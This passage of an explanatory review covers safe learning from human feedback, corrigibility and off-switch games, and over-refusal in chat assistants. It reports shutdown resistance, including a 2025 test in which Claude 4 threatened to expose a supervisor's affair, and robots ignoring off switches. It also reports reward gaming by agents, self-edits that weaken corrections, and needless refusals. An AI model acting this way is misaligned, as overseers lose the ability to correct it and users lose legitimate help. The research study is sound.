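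Rare dangers cause the same problem. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from. Even at a tenth of a second per frame, a person would need about 350 eight-hour days to watch them all. Saunders and colleagues estimated a year or more and concluded that their method wouldn't scale to such games. They suggested agents that seek out catastrophes early, while the person is still watching, or calling the person back only when the agent is about to enter unfamiliar territory.

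The idea has since moved from games to physical robots, as in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025). Some of these methods get more information out of each intervention. RLIF treats a person taking over as a penalty, so the robot can learn from the decision to intervene even if the person's correction isn't very good. HIL-SERL also stores the corrections as examples for the robot to learn from.

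These methods generally still need a person to watch the robot, decide when to intervene and supply the correction. *UniIntervene++* (2026) assigns these tasks to a second learned agent, which also decides when to return control. Unlike the Blocker, this agent keeps learning alongside the robot, so in principle it could adapt when the robot finds a gap in its oversight. A person remains as a backup, whereas in the Atari experiments the person stopped supervising after a few hours.

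### Disasters that the agent only imagines

An agent could avoid the need for constant watching if it described what it might do and asked a person about it first. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, built a method called ReQueST that works this way:

1. Collect data from the environment and train a *world model*, a neural network that predicts what will happen after each action.
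2. Use the world model to invent sequences of behaviour that would be informative to ask about.
3. Ask a person to label each moment in these sequences as good, unsafe or neutral, and train a *reward model* to predict the labels.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the person is satisfied with what the reward model has learned.
5. Release an agent that plans ahead with the world model and picks the plan with the highest predicted reward.

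ReQueST generates four kinds of imagined behaviour for a person to label. The first is sequences on which several copies of the reward model disagree, because a label there helps resolve the disagreement. The second is sequences with the highest predicted reward, since some of these will be bad behaviour that the reward model has wrongly learned to score highly. The third is sequences with the lowest predicted reward, to check what the model scores as unsafe. The fourth is sequences unlike any the person has labelled before.

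A sequence can be informative without being realistic, so ReQueST picks the one that maximises

informativeness + λ × log(probability of the sequence under the world model).

If λ is zero, the method's questions can involve events that could never happen, while a large λ keeps them close to ordinary behaviour. The best setting depended on the task. In a car-racing game, the agent did best when every imagined sequence followed the world model, but in a simple navigation task it needed imagined sequences that could include places it would hardly ever reach.

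In the navigation task, the agent has to reach a goal in the lower left of a square map and avoid a trap in the upper right. During training it starts in the lower left, far from the trap, but in the test it starts in the upper right and has to get around the trap. Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with two agents that could ask only about things they had actually done.

Those agents rarely went near the trap in training, so they didn't learn to identify any unsafe positions, and they failed 75% of the time in the test. The ReQueST agent got feedback on the trap without going there. Its reward model identified every unsafe position, and the agent never entered one.

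The two comparison agents are a small example of what the Upstate Weekly News essay warns about. They made almost no dangerous errors in training, so they lacked information about the trap and were dangerous in a new situation. ReQueST shows that a learner can get that information without falling into the trap.

But the world model also needs data, and in these experiments it came from random exploration that could itself enter unsafe places. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that one world model can serve many later tasks, so the data need not be collected again for each one. They add that the data could instead come from careful experts or records of past failures. The experiments also replaced human labellers with a program that always labelled the behaviour correctly.

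### Apples at the edge of a cliff

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) removed both shortcuts. Their agent sees a three-dimensional arena from a first-person view and has to eat three apples, one of them behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. The arena has no walls, and falling off the edge counts as unsafe.

Twenty paid contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arena by keyboard, with instructions to go everywhere but not to fall off. A world model learned from their 15,000 recordings to generate video of what the agent would see. Contractors then watched 700 short generated clips and drew a curve under each one to show how well the agent was doing at each moment. The curve rose as an apple got closer and dropped to the lowest value near the edge. This labelling took only ten hours. The first 500 clips showed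 random behaviour, and the other 200 showed behaviour that the reward model rated especially good or bad.

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent ate all three apples, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned not to fall. ReQueST had between 3 and 20 times fewer unsafe events, and all of those during its training were slips by the contractors. The agent itself never fell during training, but on a real cliff a contractor's fall would be at least as bad.

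Rahtz and colleagues also trained a version after removing every recording that contained a fall, and the resulting agent was about as safe. Neither the world model nor the reward model was trained on a real fall, so the agent had learned to stay away from the edge purely from people's judgements of what getting too close looked like. This is strong evidence against the claim that feedback must come from the learner's own harmful mistakes.

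With the safer method, the agent ate two apples on average instead of three. The method also needed 170 hours of human work, and it was slow because it repeatedly generated 128 possible futures and chose among them. Even with 50 machines in parallel, playing one 15-second episode took about 15 minutes.

In a second version of the arena, the environment communicates the reward through the distance between two red blocks. The ordinary agent learned to push the blocks far apart, which kept its reward high for the rest of the episode. Eating an apple then no longer changed the reward, so the agent could hardly learn the task. Like the software update that turned Viking 1's antenna away, this mistake cut off the feedback that could have corrected it. ReQueST was the only method that could do the task, because people had already marked touching the blocks as bad in the imagined clips.

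ReQueST needs situations that are nearly unsafe, so that people can warn the agent before it does harm. Rahtz and colleagues mention a robot carrying a porcelain cup over a stone floor, where there is almost no intermediate stage between a safe grip and a broken cup. The method also needs people who can recognise danger. A contractor can easily see that the agent is close to a cliff, but a more capable system might tamper with its reward in a way that nobody watching would notice.

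### Learning from the first accident

Sometimes no person can watch or judge the agent, and the only sign of danger is an accident. In those cases, researchers have tried to get as much information as possible from each accident.

Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, used a *shield*, a filter that prevents an agent from taking certain actions in certain situations. Their shield starts empty. Each time the agent does something catastrophic, the shield stores the situation and the action and blocks that combination from then on, so the agent can make each catastrophic mistake only once.

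The test used a grid world where the agent walks to a goal and some squares may contain lava. The agent lost 1,000 points for stepping into lava and earned 10 for reaching the goal. Only the agent with a shield learned the best policy. A standard agent without a shield usually ended up not moving at all, probably because it kept repeating the same heavily penalized mistakes and learned that moving was bad. An agent designed to avoid risk also learned to stay almost still. It made fewer mistakes than the shielded agent but hardly ever reached the goal.

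Ten agents that shared one shield learned the best policy about ten times faster than ten agents with separate shields, and made fewer mistakes as a group. If a fleet of cars shared a shield, one car's crash would let the shield protect the other cars from the same kind of crash, but with 1,000 kinds of crash, the fleet could still have 1,000 crashes.

This kind of shield also depends on situations repeating exactly and on the agent finding out immediately which action was to blame. Both conditions hold in the grid world, but on a real road no two situations are identical, and the decisive error may come long before the collision. Shperberg and colleagues suggest combining the shield with a neural network that generalises to similar cases. That network could make errors too, as the Blocker did in Road Runner.

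A *safety critic* is a neural network that estimates how likely an action is to lead to failure, and it does generalise. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, deliberately trained one to overestimate this risk. Before acting, the agent draws a possible action from its policy and the critic estimates its risk. If the estimate is above a limit, the agent draws again, up to 100 times, and if nothing passes, it takes the action with the lowest estimate. Overestimating provides a margin for error, but it can also make the agent reject an acceptable action, such as one with a true risk of 2% that the critic estimates at 6% when the limit is 3%.

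In simulated tasks such as pushing a block without toppling it or teaching a four-legged robot to walk, the method reduced failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. Its agents performed about as well as those trained without any safety rule. Stricter limits led to fewer failures but slower learning.

Even when Bharadhwaj and colleagues allowed no risk, the agents still failed several times, mostly early in training when the critic's estimates were poor. They state that an agent that learns about danger only from a signal that it has failed must fail a few times. For this kind of learner, the essay's premise is correct. The Pong agent had no catastrophes because a person who already knew what to avoid passed that knowledge on.

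### Whether caution carries over to the real world

Someone could accept all of these results and still object that habits learned where errors are harmless may be dangerous where errors do harm. Training in simulation is the most common way to make errors harmless, but Saunders and colleagues doubted in 2017 that it would be enough, and thought it would need better simulators and better methods for transferring what an agent has learned. They were especially sceptical about tasks that involve people, where safety matters most, because nobody could accurately simulate how a person changes strategy in response to an AI system.

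People gave the agent in the arena the lowest possible score whenever it imagined getting too close to an edge, so it had no reason to become careless about edges. It learned a bad habit from an automatic bonus that the researchers had added for eating apples. The agent received the bonus when its predicted reward rose above a threshold and then dropped suddenly. It found that it could walk up to an apple, turn sharply away, look back and collect the bonus again. Careless or useless habits like this one come from gaps in the feedback, which can occur both in practice and in real use.

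A more serious concern is that developers may not be able to tell whether the practice was good enough. In principle, they could run the finished agent inside its world model and count the accidents before releasing it. Rahtz and colleagues couldn't do this, because their world models lost coherence during long episodes and didn't match the arena closely enough. Apples appeared and disappeared, and sometimes the whole scene became a jumble of colours.

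They also chose some settings of the reward model by checking how well the agents performed in the arena itself, which they admit wouldn't be possible in the real world. A developer who tunes a system this way is learning from real errors, even if the agent doesn't learn from them.

The evidence for transfer is also narrow. The agent in the arena used a world model of that same arena, and the navigation agent faced a new starting point on an otherwise unchanged map. The Pong agent stayed in the same game and still went back to catastrophic moves after it lost its overseer. None of these experiments tested whether caution carries over to a different environment with higher stakes.

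Rahtz and colleagues suggest that a robot could practise with plastic cups instead of the porcelain cup, in the hope that what it learns will carry over. The people who judge its practice could treat every dropped plastic cup as if it were porcelain, which would give the robot good reason to hold on tightly. But they can do this only for dangers they already know about. If porcelain also cracks when gripped too hard, a robot that has practised on plastic may have learned to squeeze hard enough to break it.

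## A robot that learns its owner's wishes and can be switched off

A parent can take the peanut sauce out of the cooking robot's hand only if the robot lets go. The agent in the Atari experiments could not resist intervention, because the researchers' software replaced its action whatever it did. A more capable robot might hold on to the sauce or disable its own off switch. Safety then depends partly on whether the robot lets people stop it, and learning more about what they want can make it less likely to let them.

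### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a robot would have a reason to leave its off switch alone. An agent with a fixed goal usually has a reason to disable the switch, since it can't achieve anything once it is off. Their robot instead tries to do what is best for a person, without being sure what that is. It has three options:

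1. Act at once, without giving the person a chance to object.
2. Propose the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off.
3. Switch itself off.

Suppose the cooking robot is deciding whether to serve a new curry. Serving it is worth +1 if the family likes it and −1 if not, and switching off is worth 0. The robot assigns probability p to the family liking it. A parent knows whether they will like it, but makes the wrong decision with probability e.

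Acting at once is worth p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. If the robot waits, it serves a good curry when the parent rightly allows it and a bad one when the parent wrongly allows it. Waiting is therefore worth

p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e = p − e.

The robot does better by waiting than by acting as long as p is below 1 − e. It does better by waiting than by switching itself off as long as p is above e. If the parent is wrong 5% of the time, the values are:

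| Robot's confidence in the curry | Value of acting | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.94 |

When the robot is 60% confident that a curry is good, it benefits a great deal from the parent's judgement. At 99% confidence, a curry that the parent stops is about five times as likely to be good as bad, so the robot does better by ignoring the switch. The robot accepts the switch only because it expects to learn something from the parent's decision, and this reason disappears as it learns what the parent wants.

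If the parent never errs, the robot never gains by disabling the switch, whatever it believes about the curry. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds in general. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the model to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

The fixed error rate above is a simplification. In the original model, people err mostly when little is at stake. By its formula, a parent who is wrong 5% of the time about a gain or loss of 1 would be wrong only 0.3% of the time about a gain or loss of 2, so the robot would wait unless it was more than 99.7% confident. This is reassuring if people judge important cases better, but a parent who doesn't know that a sauce contains peanuts may approve it without hesitation.

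A robot also shouldn't accept every attempt to stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car knows fairly well what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving, so the car shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

### What obedience costs

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives many orders and treats each one as evidence of what the person wants. It proves that if the person sometimes gives a wrong order, a robot that draws the best possible inference from all the orders does better on average than one that always obeys. If a parent has ordered mild curry fifty times and then orders an extremely hot one, the obedient robot makes it, while the other robot may conclude the order was a slip and make a mild one.

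In the simulations, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed orders only when they were the best ones. At that point it was producing the most value it could for the person. When people made more errors, the robot took longer to learn what they wanted, because their orders were less reliable evidence, but it eventually gained more from disobeying them.

This result assumes that the robot has a correct model of what people might care about. Suppose the parents care about taste and price, but the robot's model includes only taste. When a parent orders lentils instead of steak, the robot may treat the order as an error and cook the steak. In the simulations, a robot whose model lacked something people cared about obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included things people didn't care about obeyed more than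 it needed to, because it could find a possible reason for more of its orders, but it still did as well as possible in the end. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the side of a model that is too complex.

They also let the robot test its own model. The robot obeyed the first ten orders and checked, for each one, whether the wishes it would infer from that order alone would lead it to choose the same action. If the actions often differed, the model was probably missing something, and the robot went on obeying. The test improved results for robots with incomplete models and barely worsened them for the others.

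### A robot with an error in its goal

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a robot that would pass this test and still be dangerous. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework for robots that learn a person's goal while working with them. Suppose the robot can't tell two actions apart, and whenever it tries to take the better one, it takes the worse one. It sees the person repeatedly choose what looks like a single action and predicts this perfectly. Once it starts acting on its own, it takes the worse one every time. If the better action was shutting down, the robot would permanently ignore shutdown orders.

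Carey's main example is a game in which a risky action gives people either +2 or −50, with equal probability, and only they know which. A cautious action always gives them +1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which makes the robot count the −50 outcome as +54. Otherwise its reward function is correct. The faulty robot prefers the risky action whatever people order. In 5% of games the robot is faulty and the outcome is −50, which lowers the average by 2.5 points. Since no game can yield more than 2, the overall average is negative.

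Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot is free to ignore it. The faulty robot is uncertain about what people want, as the off-switch game requires, but carrying on looks better than stopping under every possibility it considers. A shutdown order therefore gives it no reason to stop.

The result changes if the programmers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders. People can then order the cautious action and shut down any robot that does something else. They get 1 point in 90% of games and 0 in the rest, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the situation where the switch works if it can, and the average then becomes negative again.

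Carey considered two repairs. The first gives the robot a large reward for shutting down, but then a robot without any fault shuts down too, and people gain nothing. The second gives the robot exactly the reward it would expect from continuing, but then even a tiny benefit from avoiding the switch, such as being able to reuse its parts, is enough to make the robot avoid it.

The worked example involves a faulty reward function, but Carey notes that a wrong *prior* (the probabilities the robot starts with) can cause the same problems. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that people can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system contains serious errors. The robot must also have no incentive to remove it.

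### When the robot has nothing left to learn

The "fully updated deference" objection is that even a robot with no programming error will eventually stop deferring to people. The robot defers because people know something about its goal that it doesn't, so once it has learned everything it can from them, it has no further reason to defer. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents this as MIRI's response to the research programme of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley.

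A robot that foresees this may resist even earlier. Suppose it is 60% confident in the curry, so waiting for the parent is worth 0.55. It could instead disable the switch, watch the family at meals until it can judge the curry with an error rate of 1%, and then decide. That plan is worth 0.60 − 0.01 = 0.59, so the robot gains by disabling the switch while it is still very uncertain. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the robot learns only from the person's use of the switch, and they warn that other sources of information could give it a reason to disable the switch first.

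This does no harm if the robot ends up with the right answer, because it then overrides people only when they are wrong. The danger is that it becomes confident of something false. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that is. Such an AI might readily accept corrections about the colour without ever doubting that it should make paperclips.

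A robot could realistically draw false conclusions about its owner's wishes, because it has to infer them from behaviour, and people don't always act on their wishes. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the standard models of how behaviour relates to wishes are wrong in most applications. It cites experiments in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred goal, although improving the model reduced them.

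People want an off switch in case the robot hasn't learned their values correctly. If the robot respects the switch only when its model of those values is right, the switch fails when the model is wrong, which is when people need it. Defenders of learning under uncertainty can reply that this is a problem of learning values correctly, and that a robot which solves it doesn't need an off switch, but people would still need one for a robot that hasn't solved it.

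### Keeping the robot uncertain

One response is to limit how confident the robot can become. If the robot could never be more than 94% confident in the curry, it would always wait for a parent who is wrong 5% of the time.

But the robot gives up value whenever it is less confident than it should be. If the curry really has a 99% chance of success, waiting yields 0.94 instead of 0.98. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. A robot with no idea what people want can't choose a sensible action to propose.

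Uncertainty also leads the robot to defer only if the person's decision could reduce that uncertainty. Suppose the robot is 60% confident and believes that the parent allows half of all dishes at random. Waiting is then worth 0.10 and acting is worth 0.20, so the robot acts, even if it stays uncertain. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises the conditions for deference as the robot being uncertain about the goal in a well-calibrated way and believing that people's interventions are reasonably rational signals of that goal. If either condition is weaker, the robot has less reason to defer.

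Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is more optimistic about meeting these conditions. When people urgently ask a system to stop, their request is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous. A system that cares about human preferences may also dislike defying a request, apart from any other consequences. Thorstad compares this to a dog that would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when told to. A system that kept going towards a catastrophe after an emphatic warning would have to be badly confused about what people want or care very little about it. Thorstad argues that the usual arguments for shutdown resistance haven't shown that either is likely.

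Carey's faulty robot is confused in this way because of a single wrong sign. So the disagreement is partly about how often training produces errors that also stop a system from understanding a warning. The evidence so far is limited. In a 2025 experiment that Thorstad describes, Claude 4 read fictional emails about a supervisor who planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. Thorstad accepts that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, but thinks we would need much more evidence to predict that a system about to cause an existential catastrophe would resist too.

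### Making acceptance of correction a separate requirement

The alternative is to require the robot to accept correction regardless of what it believes about its goal. Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the term *corrigible* for such systems in 2015. A corrigible system pursues its ordinary goal but shuts down when asked. It doesn't prevent people from using the switch or manipulate them into using it, and it builds only successors that behave the same way.

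Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proved that no single reward function can guarantee all of this in every world where the agent can shut down or tamper with its reward and where some catastrophes earn it points. The proposed solution is to score five things separately, in this order of priority:

1. Waiting for permission.
2. Keeping the off switch working.
3. Telling the truth.
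4. Avoiding irreversible effects.
5. Doing the task.

The weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for acting without permission. For example, if a good curry adds at most 1 point and serving it without permission subtracts 20, the robot waits even when it is 99.9% confident. If the system has to learn the five scores and plans imperfectly, it may sometimes violate a safety requirement, but the probability of a violation stays below a limit that shrinks as the learning and planning errors shrink.

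In the curry game, a robot that always waits loses at most e points compared with acting, which is 0.05 points if the parent is wrong 5% of the time. When the robot is 99% confident, waiting loses 0.04 points. This is a small loss in exchange for protection against overconfidence. If the robot's "99%" judgements are right less than 95% of the time, waiting scores better on average.

The calculation leaves out the parent's time, and it assumes that the parent knows which dishes are good. Nayebi shows that a corrigible system can still do more harm than good, because it lets people stop it but can't make them do so. The guarantee of a net benefit holds only if the overseer switches the system off whenever the available information favours stopping. Like a learner with a mentor, a corrigible cooking robot will still serve the peanut sauce if the parent approves it.

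Others have given shutdown the same priority. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that obeying a shutdown instruction is a more tractable requirement than most moral ones because it is less ambiguous. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to modify any goal so that a system pursuing it accepts updates, even if the system wasn't already trying to serve people.

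It remains unclear whose corrections the system should accept. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to people with legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction, even a malicious one. According to the paper, no one has yet solved the problem of designing an agent that defers to legitimate authority but still refuses to help with misuse.

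Another proposal is to make the system neutral about how long it runs. Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested this in 2026 with agents that collect coins in small grid worlds and can press a button to make a run longer. They trained the agents to show no preference between short and long runs and to collect as many coins as possible in whatever time they had. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

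Thorstad argues that this neutrality imposes a high "safety tax". Suppose a short run allows the agent to collect one coin and a long run allows ten. An ordinary agent extends the run and gets ten, while a neutral agent extends it half the time and averages 5.5. The more coins a long run offers, the more the neutral agent loses. It still gets a perfect usefulness score, because Cullen and colleagues compare each run only with the best possible run of the same length. They acknowledge that this differs from everyday usefulness. *Corrigibility Transformation* also mentions the performance penalty, and adds that the approach doesn't fully ensure corrigibility.

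In these examples, the trade-off is smallest when the robot treats permission as a separate requirement and works with a reliable parent. It is much larger if the robot needs approval for thousands of actions a day, or if it must give up any interest in continuing its work.

### When corrections stop having an effect

A robot that lets people switch it off may still fail to learn from them afterwards. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) argues that this is a particular danger for systems that can rewrite the way they learn. The paper calls a system *teachable* if it can still learn from new corrections and apply them generally after any sequence of changes it is allowed to make to itself.

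Suppose the cooking robot can edit its own learning rule and keeps any edit that raises its average score. Corrections from the parents interrupt its work, so an edit that halves the effect of each correction slightly raises the score. After ten such edits, a complaint that once made the robot use 10 grams less salt makes it use about 0.01 grams less. The robot still cooks well, accepts every complaint and runs its update procedure each time, so a test of its current behaviour would find nothing wrong.

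Wang and colleagues describe two other ways a system could lose teachability. It could discard concepts that don't help its score, such as consent or deception, and then be unable to draw general lessons from corrections involving them. Or it could adopt a rule of rejecting any future edit that would make it more responsive to people. None of this requires the system to be hostile to its overseers. It would also explain how developers could mistake compliance for alignment, a concern raised in the Upstate Weekly News essay.

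The logical point is sound, because good behaviour now doesn't prove that a later correction will work. Neural networks can also lose some of their ability to learn during long training, even when they can't modify themselves. But whether self-modifying systems would tend to make themselves less teachable is a separate question, and the evidence that they would is weak.

Wang and colleagues trained two versions of a small classifier on artificial data, stopping one early and giving the other more than twice as much updating. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 91.7% and 91.5%. After both received the same correction, the version that stopped early improved by 0.50 percentage points on new examples and the other by 0.44. The reported spread in each result was between 0.3 and 0.4 points, several times larger than the difference between them. Neither version could rewrite its learning rule,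 so the experiment tested longer training rather than self-modification. Wang and colleagues call it a toy study.

Wang and colleagues' practical proposals are more convincing. Developers could give a system a fixed set of corrections after each major change and measure how far its behaviour moves, including in cases the corrections didn't mention. They could reject any self-edit that improves performance but lowers this measure below a minimum. They could also reserve part of the system for learning from corrections, so that ordinary training can't use it up. Wang and colleagues accept that this may reduce performance and compare it to the braking distance a driver leaves.

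A system might respond well to the test corrections and still ignore others. Nayebi proved that no procedure can determine, for every agent that an attacker might have modified, whether it will ever stop being corrigible. Corrigibility can still be certified over a limited number of steps. Wang and colleagues also warn that the check on self-edits is useless if the system can rewrite it, so they recommend enforcing the check from outside. Carey's off switch had the same weakness, since the faulty robot obeyed the switch only when it couldn't find a way to bypass it.

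## Chat assistants trained to be both helpful and harmless

A chat assistant can fail by giving a dangerous answer or by refusing a harmless request, which researchers call *over-refusal*. Researchers can measure both failures. If making an assistant safer makes it less aligned, training that reduces dangerous answers should increase over-refusal or make the assistant worse at its work in some other way.

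### The conflict in 2022

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained assistants at Anthropic on two separate sets of human judgements. For helpfulness, paid workers asked a model for help with ordinary tasks and chose the more helpful of two answers at each turn. For harmlessness, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery, and chose the more *harmful* answer.

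A *preference model* then learned to score answers to predict people's choices. If one answer scores r points more than another, the predicted chance that people prefer it is 1/(1 + e^(−r)), so a one-point lead gives about 73%. Reinforcement learning then pushed the assistant towards answers with high scores. The harmful answers did little damage because they went to workers who had asked for them as a test.

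A preference model trained only on the helpfulness data did much worse than chance at picking the less harmful answer, and one trained only on the harmlessness data did much worse than chance at picking the more helpful answer. The two qualities therefore conflicted in these data.

But a preference model trained on a mixture could judge both helpfulness and harmlessness, and larger models did so more easily. When the researchers made harmlessness errors count ten times as much, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a model with 13 million parameters (adjustable numbers) and by only 1.5% in a model with 52 billion. Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. Part of the conflict therefore arose because the small models could not tell the two apart.

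Early versions of the assistant were also evasive. They often recommended therapy when a user expressed any displeasure. A reply like "I can't answer that" probably scores very well on harmlessness, and the assistant only has to recognise a harmful request to give it, which is easier than learning to be helpful. The data made this worse because workers kept choosing the more harmful answer, so it contained examples of what to avoid but few good replies to harmful requests.

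This counts against the Upstate Weekly News essay's premise that useful feedback comes from mistakes. The assistant had plenty of information about bad answers, but it became evasive because it had too little about good ones. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) identified another cause: workers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. They replaced human judgements of harmlessness with about ten written principles. Models used these principles first to criticise and rewrite their own answers, then to compare pairs of answers. The resulting assistant was less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than assistants trained on human judgements, and it explained its objections instead of avoiding the subject. However, the researchers told the workers who evaluated it to prefer the less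 evasive of two equally harmless answers, so the comparison favoured this style.

### Counting needless refusals

A refusal doesn't show whether the request was harmless, as in apple tasting, so researchers write requests they know to be harmless and count how many the assistant refuses. Many of these requests contain alarming words. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which means closing a computer program, and *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) includes a user who wants to "destroy" an inbox before Monday.

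*XSTest* (2023), an early test set, shows that a simple guardrail can make a model refuse more safe prompts. A Mistral model fully refused two of the 250 safe prompts without a standing instruction to behave safely, and 24 (9.6%) with one.

A low over-refusal rate means little by itself, because a model that answers everything never over-refuses. *OR-Bench* (2024) therefore combines 80,000 harmless prompts that look risky with 600 toxic ones. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, used this and three other test sets on 21 models that anyone can download. Five of them had these results on OR-Bench:

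| Model | Toxic prompts answered unsafely | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-3-7B | 0.00% | 9.47% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.30% | 11.12% |
| Airavata-7B | 11.70% | 40.70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.71% | 0.26% |

Across all 21 models, the correlation between the two rates was −0.03, so a model's refusal rate gives essentially no information about how safe it is. Airavata refused far more harmless prompts than Qwen and also gave far more unsafe answers.

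This doesn't rule out a trade-off within a single model. The 21 models differ in size, data and quality of training, and a badly trained model can be bad at both tasks. Of the five models in the table, Falcon, Qwen and DeepSeek are the only ones that no other model beats on both measures. Qwen's rate of needless refusals is almost nine percentage points lower than Falcon's, and its rate of unsafe answers is 0.16 points higher. DeepSeek's rate of needless refusals is only another half a point lower than Qwen's, but its rate of unsafe answers is almost 30 points higher.

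The figures for unsafe answers are less certain than those for refusals. Other language models graded the answers, and the grades from two models of different families matched closely on over-refusal but much less on harmfulness.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI's assistants used to learn which requests to answer and which to refuse. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how this goes wrong. They asked o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, for the electrical details needed to ignite a firework compound from a distance. o3 supplied the details when the request read like a technical exercise but refused when the wording sounded slightly more suspicious, though both requests were for the same information.

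Their alternative, *safe completions*, judges the answer. Each answer to a safety-related prompt gets a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, and

reward = helpfulness × safety.

Suppose a student asks how a dangerous pathogen spreads. An answer with full laboratory details might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, which gives a reward of 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, which gives a reward of 0.1. A general explanation without operational details might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, which gives a reward of 0.6, so training favours the general explanation. When even a general explanation would be unsafe, the assistant can still earn some reward by explaining its refusal and suggesting alternatives.

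Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which used safe completions. Human reviewers who hadn't seen OpenAI's content rules judged answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

| Model | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Test model with refusal training | 87% | 30% |
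| Test model with safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The unsafe answers also became less severe. On prompts related to biological weapons, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's. GPT-5 Thinking differs from o3 in many other ways, so the comparison between the two test models is better evidence of the method's effect.

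However, on a four-point helpfulness scale, the test model with safe completions gained only a little on harmless and ambiguous requests and more than a full point on malicious ones. A bare refusal scores 1, a refusal with safety information scores 2, and a refusal with useful alternatives can score 3, so much of the gain may come from better refusals. The model did slightly worse on safety for malicious requests about illicit activity, though Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably minor.

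### A second model that comments on the first

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Waltz*, trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to work together:

1. The conversation model drafts an answer.
2. The feedback model decides whether the draft is unsafe or a needless refusal. If it is either, the feedback model writes advice.
3. The conversation model revises its answer.

The conversation model earns 1 point for an answer that is safe and not a needless refusal, and 0 otherwise. The feedback model earns a point when its advice turns a bad answer into a good one and loses a point when its advice spoils a good one, provided it diagnosed the draft correctly. It also gets smaller rewards for accurate diagnoses and a readable format.

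Unsafe answers on WildJailbreak, a set of prompts designed to trick models, fell from 39.0% to 4.6%. Needless refusals on the hardest part of OR-Bench fell from 45.3% to 9.9%. Averages over all the test sets show where the improvement came from:

| System | Unsafe answers | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.5% | 25.7% |
| Original model with a safety filter | 9.0% | 29.8% |
| One model trained to avoid both errors | 12.2% | 8.6% |
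| The same trained model with a safety filter | 5.3% | 14.9% |
| Two models trained together | 3.7% | 7.6% |

The filter replaces any answer it flags as unsafe with a refusal, so it made the assistant safer but less helpful. Training one model to avoid both unsafe answers and needless refusals reduced both, and accounts for about 17 points of the 18-point drop in needless refusals. The second model mostly reduced unsafe answers. General ability hardly changed, with accuracy on graduate-level science questions falling from 34.8% to 33.8%.

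The training prompts came from the same collections as the two main tests. On FORTRESS, a separate collection, unsafe answers still fell from 40.4% to 6.2%, but needless refusals fell only from 6.0% to 5.4%. The large drop in needless refusals therefore appeared only on prompts similar to those in training. FORTRESS had fewer needless refusals to begin with, though, so the small drop there doesn't show that the method fails on unfamiliar prompts.

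### What it means when both scores improve

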